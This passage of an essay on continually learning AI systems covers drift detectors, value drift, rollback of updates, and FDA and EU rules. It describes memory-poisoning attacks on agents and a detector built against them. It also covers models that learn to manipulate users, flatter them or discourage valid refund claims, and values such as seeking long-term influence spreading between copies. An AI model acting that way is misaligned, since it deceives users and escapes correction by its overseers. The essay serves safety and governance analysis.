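The authors doubt that forecasting will always be possible. Their first worry is chaos, which is why long-range weather forecasts fail. If two copies of the assistant differ by 0.1 percentage points in how often they give warnings, and the difference doubles every week, it will reach 51 points after nine weeks. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about three weeks.

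They also worry that a system may settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour, depending on its early experience. Users can reinforce a pattern by rewarding behaviour typical of it. Even if a hundred test runs all end in harmless patterns, a rare sequence of requests may still lead to a harmful one, so testing can reveal the danger but can't rule it out.

Kongsilp's simulated shop shows that the worry is realistic. Of five identical copies trained the same way, two did well and three collapsed, so a forecast based on the successful runs would have been wrong about the others. The collapses started only after the simulated shoppers became polite, so a company that tests with unrealistic users may miss failures that would occur with real ones.

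Pacchiardi and colleagues present no experiments, and they consider the severity of both problems an open empirical question. They suggest choosing learning methods that make small differences shrink over time, and limiting how much a system can learn between checks. Both suggestions are sensible, but a method that erases differences between copies will also erase some of what each copy has learned from its own users.

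### Two drift detectors

Detectors that monitor a system during use need fewer resources than long test runs. Two detectors from 2026 are both described with the word "drift", but they measure quite different things.

In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for stored memories that cause an agent to act wrongly. To collect training data, they stop an agent just before it acts and let it continue twice, once with its memories intact and once after a language model has removed any suspicious instruction from one of them. They repeat this three times and record whether removing the instruction usually changed the next action, stopped an attack, prevented a rule violation or let the agent complete a task it otherwise failed. They then train a smaller model to predict these effects without running the agent twice.

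Across three benchmarks and three agents, the detector scored a memory that caused one of these effects higher than a harmless one 77% to 94% of the time. It is less useful in practice than these figures suggest, because harmful memories are rare. On the hardest benchmark, about 41 of every 1,000 retrieved memories were harmful in the best case. With a threshold that flags 10% of the harmless memories, the detector would catch 23 of the 41 and wrongly flag 96 others. The best general-purpose model tested, Claude Opus 5, would catch 16.

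The detector worked well as a defence. It rewrites the memories it flags, usually leaving the useful parts intact. On one benchmark it cut the simplest attack's success rate from 46.7% to 5.3% and added only about 1.5 seconds to each task.

But attackers had planted the memories in these tests, so Pan and colleagues didn't test memories that go wrong through ordinary learning, such as a false refund rule from an honest passenger. The method also changes one memory at a time, so it can't detect two memories that are harmless separately but harmful together. Part of its score records only that the agent's next action changed. Whether the change was an improvement depends on what the language model removed and on the benchmark's rules about attacks and violations.

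*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) presents a tool for detecting when a coding assistant forgets instructions or repeats old mistakes during a long session. The tool compares each user message with example sentences that describe good and bad working habits. The drift score is the average similarity to the three closest good examples minus the average similarity to the three closest bad ones.

On 100 invented messages, the detector gave a good message a better score than a bad one 92% of the time. But that was after Wang had improved the examples by studying the detector's mistakes on those same messages. Before that, the figure was 84%. In the abstract, Wang reports 83% for messages from real sessions, but writes in the body of the paper that the results of that test will follow.

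The bigger problem is that the detector never reads the assistant's answers. If a company replaced the model with a much worse one, the same messages would get the same scores. The detector can recognise requests that invite a mistake, but it can't show that the assistant has changed. Showing its alerts to six commercial models barely changed their average safety score (0.840 with alerts, 0.830 without), although the models did get better at resisting false claims about earlier agreements (0.871 with alerts, 0.800 without).

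The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests looking inside the model instead. If researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, they could check after every update that those features still worked, perhaps before any change appeared in the model's answers. This is still a research goal, because current methods for finding such features assume a model that stays the same.

### When values change as well as skills

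A model that keeps learning could also come to pursue different aims. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways this might happen.

The first is ordinary training in a badly chosen environment. Before release, a developer can remove tasks that reward dishonesty, but nobody selects the jobs that customers give a model afterwards. The essay compares this with people who become less honest about their time when their pay depends on billable hours. If the railway rewarded its assistant for closing cases quickly, the assistant might learn to talk passengers out of valid claims. The effect may also spread beyond the job, since researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly elsewhere.

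A model might also change its values by thinking about them. In what the researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization, an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. People do this when they start from everyday moral intuitions and end up as utilitarians, who care only about total welfare. A model told to be both helpful and honest will meet cases where it can't be both, and may settle on a general ranking of the two. If it has written memory, it can save that ranking and build on it in later sessions.

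The third way is spread between copies. If many copies share a store of notes or learn from each other's work, one copy's conclusion can reach all of them. The essay cites Alex Mallen's argument that values such as seeking long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because a copy that holds them has a reason to pass them on. Some chatbot personas have already spread indirectly, by persuading users to post prompts that bring the personas back in other conversations.

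The essay also gives reasons to doubt all this. A model may think about how to reach its goals without ever questioning them. Good training before release may give it values that survive reflection, and a developer could add a little more of that training every day. People can read and delete a model's notes, and limiting how far its weights can move would also limit changes in its values. Developers may also reserve systems that can change without limit for internal use. Learning after release even helps here, because it lets developers quickly correct a model when they see it misbehave in an unfamiliar situation.

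The evidence is strongest for the first route. Models trained to win approval have learned to manipulate simulated users, and narrow training has had broad side effects. The other two routes rest mostly on argument and analogies with people. They become more plausible as models reason for longer and share more memory, but nobody has shown either of them changing the values of a released model that learns from its users.

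Ordinary tests of skill could easily miss this kind of change, because an assistant that discourages valid claims may know the refund rules as well as before. To detect the change, the company would need to compare how successive versions handle a fixed set of cases in which two aims conflict, such as when a passenger has a valid claim that would cost the railway money. Even then, a different answer wouldn't always be worse. Reflection has led some people to care about the suffering of animals and others to justify atrocities, and a test that only detects changes in values wouldn't distinguish between the two.

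## Who approves an update, and how it can be undone

A test can show that a new version of a model behaves differently, but somebody has to decide whether to release it. Feedback on single answers isn't enough to decide this, because a passenger who gives the railway assistant a thumbs-up has judged only the reply she received. She doesn't know what the assistant will tell other people after learning from her. Whoever approves an update takes responsibility for those later answers and needs the power to refuse a version that users like.

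In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o but no power to block its release. Many of the company's tests couldn't block it either. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress. A company should decide which test results can block an update, and who can block one on judgment alone, before it has a candidate that users like.

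### From candidate to release

An update starts as a candidate, a new version that the public doesn't use yet. At OpenAI, developers often test many small changes separately, then combine them and test the result. The separate tests can't show how the changes interact, so the final candidate needs its own full set of tests. A company will rarely test every combination, since even five changes can form 26 combinations of two or more.

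The times in this table are rough estimates, apart from the last, which is how long OpenAI took to restore GPT-4o.

| Step | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Lost skills and known kinds of bad behaviour | Anything nobody thought to score | Minutes to hours |
| Hands-on testing by experts | An odd tone, or a pattern that no test measures | Rare failures, and slow changes the experts have got used to | Days |
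| Trial with a few users | Common failures that annoy people | Harm that users like or don't see | Days to weeks |
| Wider release with monitoring | Rarer failures, and patterns that emerge when people compare answers | Harm that nobody reports | Hours for complaints, weeks for outcomes |
| Rollback | – | Answers the model has already given | About a day |

Only the automatic tests fit easily into Cursor's five-hour cycle. If the railway takes three weeks to settle a refund claim, a company releasing a new version every five hours would release about 100 more before learning how the first passengers' claims ended.

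A small trial limits the harm, but it also limits what the company can learn. Suppose the assistant has 100,000 conversations a day, and an update adds one false refund promise per 1,000 conversations. A two-day trial with 1% of passengers would produce about two extra false promises, which the company could easily overlook. A full release would produce about 100 a day. If the company took three days to notice and one more to restore the old version, about 400 passengers would receive a false promise.

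A company could release small updates after automatic tests alone and save hands-on testing for the scheduled reviews that set a new reference model. If it reviewed monthly and released updates at Cursor's pace, there would be 144 versions between reviews, so it would need to be able to undo a full month of updates.

### What it takes to undo an update

To be able to undo an update, the company has to save everything that shaped the model's answers, including its written memory and standing instructions as well as its weights. If the railway restores last month's weights but keeps this month's notes, a false refund rule in the notes will survive. And if the interaction that taught the false rule is still among the accepted lessons, the model will learn the rule again in the next update.

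A rollback discards less when the changes in an update can be removed separately. OpenAI's April update combined the faulty change with work on memory and fresher data, and returning to the previous version removed all of it.

To find a faulty change, a company needs to record which interactions went into each version, who or what accepted them, who approved the release, and which version gave each answer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that regulators require detailed logs of what a model has learned from use. Without such logs, it is hard to tell whether a harmful answer came from the original training, from later learning, or from both together.

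Suppose the railway discovers in June that its assistant has been making false promises. It can use the version numbers to trace the first ones to 11 May, and the log to find the 10,000 interactions behind that day's update. This narrows the search, but the railway can't tell from the log how much each interaction contributed, because they all changed the same weights. The log also contains passengers' conversations, so the railway has to protect it and decide how long to keep it.

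The most thorough way to remove one bad lesson from the weights is to go back to the last version before the lesson and repeat every update since, leaving the lesson out. If a new version is released every five hours, removing a three-week-old lesson means repeating about 100 updates. The result would still differ from a model that had never learned the lesson, because later passengers were reacting to versions that had. Subtracting the bad update's change to the weights is quicker, but it is exact only if no other updates followed, because later updates started from weights that included the change. The Initiative compares a more targeted repair to brain surgery and says nobody can yet do it reliably.

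How easily a company can remove a lesson depends on where the system stores it.

| Where the lesson is | How to remove it | What else goes | Who it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that everyone shares | Restore an earlier version and repeat the later updates without it | Everything learned since, unless the company repeats those updates | Every user |
| An adapter for one user | Delete the adapter, or retrain it on that user's other lessons | The user's other lessons, if the company deletes it | That user |
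| Editable notes | Delete the note | Little, unless the system has merged it with others | One user, or everyone if they share the notes |

Notes are the easiest to correct, as long as the system keeps the originals when it merges or shortens them. Adapters cost more to serve, but they are a reasonable compromise for lessons that text can't convey, because one person's lessons are few enough to retrain on quickly. A passenger's lesson affects the most people and is hardest to remove once it is in a shared model, so the company has the most reason to check lessons before adding them there.

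### Plans that list changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been working on rules for learning systems since 2019. It normally judges a medical device at one point in time, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains, and generally requires a new submission when the maker needs to change it. In December 2022, Congress wrote an exception into law. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, and if FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the planned changes without applying again.

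FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts, which FDA's August 2025 edition keeps:

- In the description of modifications, the maker lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often it expects to make them, whether people or software will put them into effect, and whether every device will get the same ones.
- In the modification protocol, the maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model.
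- In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what they do together.

The maker tests each new version against both the original device and the latest version, so that small losses in performance don't add up unnoticed. If a change fails and the maker can't fix the problem, the maker has to record the failure and leave the change out. The guidance is only advice, but makers have to follow a plan once FDA has authorised it, and FDA can seek to seize devices if they don't.

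Devices that update themselves can have plans too, and FDA suggests that their makers set limits on what the automatic updates may change. It gives less advice on rollback. In an appendix of questions for makers, it asks whether they will have criteria or a plan for returning to an earlier version, and whether they will rerun past patients' data on the new model and tell those patients about differences that matter to their care. The railway could similarly find every passenger who received a false promise and write to them.

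The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with a hypothetical patient monitor that sounds an alarm when someone in intensive care becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing many more real emergencies. If the retrained monitor passes its tests, the maker can release it. In a second scenario, retraining also enables the monitor to predict instability before it starts. The plan contains no way to test these predictions, so the maker must file a new submission before offering them.

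### A real update under a plan

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024, along with a plan for updating it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update, which added a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When any of these is missing, the software uses version 1 instead, as it did for 29 of the 300 patients in the test.

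The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, whose diagnoses it already knew. Version 2 identified 44.6% of the patients with the disease, compared with 41.0% for version 1, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, compared with 86.6%. That amounts to three more cases found and three fewer false positives, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Version 2 still passed, because the plan required it only to meet the original device's targets and show that neither figure had fallen by more than ten percentage points.

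Several authors work for Fibresolve's maker, and the test reused the patients from version 1's validation. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fair, but if the maker judges many updates on these 300 people, later versions may work better on them than on other patients. Ten points is also a wide margin for a device that detects fewer than half the cases.

Fibresolve shows that a planned update can work and that a maker can keep the old version running beside the new one. But it doesn't show how a plan would handle learning from users, because the developers trained the new network on data from the same group of patients as the old one and used nothing that doctors said or did with the device.

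Few AI medical devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that a team led by Patryk Dabek found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or about 17%. Inconsistent public records may explain some of the gap. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reviewed 34 radiology devices with plans and found that FDA's database disagreed with the individual device summaries for nine of them.

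The same review found no public summary that described continuous monitoring or specified how much drift would trigger retraining. The plans themselves may include these details, but makers may keep them confidential, so outsiders can't check. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, notes that makers generally lock their devices after authorisation. So FDA's rules allow for devices that learn continuously, but there is little experience of applying the rules to such devices.

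### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act's rules for systems that continue to learn apply only to those it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for credit. A provider must show that such a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after any "substantial modification". The Act's *Recital 128* (2024) exempts changes that come from continued learning if the provider determined them in advance and the first assessment covered them.

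The binding version of this exemption is in Article 43(4). *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description has to be. A provider that wrote only "accuracy will improve" probably wouldn't qualify.

Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it later learns from. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects most applicants from one town and then learns from how well its recruits perform. It gets almost no evidence about people from that town, so the error is likely to persist. Providers must eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible and have measures to address any that remain. This requirement applies to the system's design, so listing the changes in advance doesn't satisfy it.

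Providers also have to monitor their systems after release. A recital of the EU AI Act gives continued learning as one reason for this, and calls for reports to the authorities about serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property. A system could gradually become much worse without causing such an incident. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's database of adverse events has the same gap, because gradual degradation isn't a reportable event.

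None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The railway's refund assistant and Cursor's coding models probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

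### Whether a plan can cover a general model

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) treats FDA's plans as the key to regulating every kind of adaptive medical AI, including agents that improve themselves. That is optimistic. Fibresolve answers one question, so its maker can describe a change and check the result against known diagnoses. A general assistant that learns from conversation could change in many ways in the same week, including its tone, what it refuses, how well it writes Welsh and how readily it gives legal advice. FDA's hypothetical monitor needed a new submission because it gained one ability outside its plan, and a general model could gain several without anyone noticing.

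The developer may also lose control of the changes, as Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*. He imagines a developer that trains a model not to discriminate, a software company that adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent whose daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent didn't intend the change and may not have been able to detect it, while the developer, which has the expertise, didn't make the change. Laws that cover models based on the computing power used to train them may also miss a model that becomes dangerous later.

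The best reply is to set limits on behaviour instead of listing changes. The railway could commit to an assistant that, whatever it learns, makes false refund promises in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations and always asks for a booking reference before discussing someone's journey. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) proposes something similar for medicine. Makers would keep showing that certain risks stay within set limits, and systems that stayed well within them could be reviewed less often.

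This still requires a list of the behaviours that matter, but that list is shorter than one of everything training might change. A company can add to the list after each failure, as OpenAI did with flattery. It can't cover a failure that nobody has thought of, so hands-on review is still necessary.

Another reply is to approve a system for a limited time. In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger checks afterwards, such as repeating the benchmarks periodically and having clinicians review samples of the output (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* objects that the paper doesn't explain how to set the requirements a device would have to meet, a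 step the blog says should come first. FDA has received more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice, and has not yet decided.

Approving repeated updates also requires a fair way to compare results when the test cases have changed along with the model. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the FDA propose separating three effects. Suppose an old version scores 80 on last year's cases and 70 on this year's harder ones, while the new version scores 75 on last year's cases and 78 on this year's. The new version is eight points better on current cases and five points worse on old ones, but comparing only 80 with 78 would suggest a small decline. Whether the loss on old cases matters depends on whether patients like last year's still come in.

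The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that evaluators state how long their results remain valid. For a general assistant, I would combine this expiry date with limits on behaviour.

The limits would apply between reviews. If nobody completed a review by the expiry date, the company would have to return to the last approved version. That version might use outdated ticket names, but the company could carry the new ones over as notes, which a reviewer can read in a few minutes.
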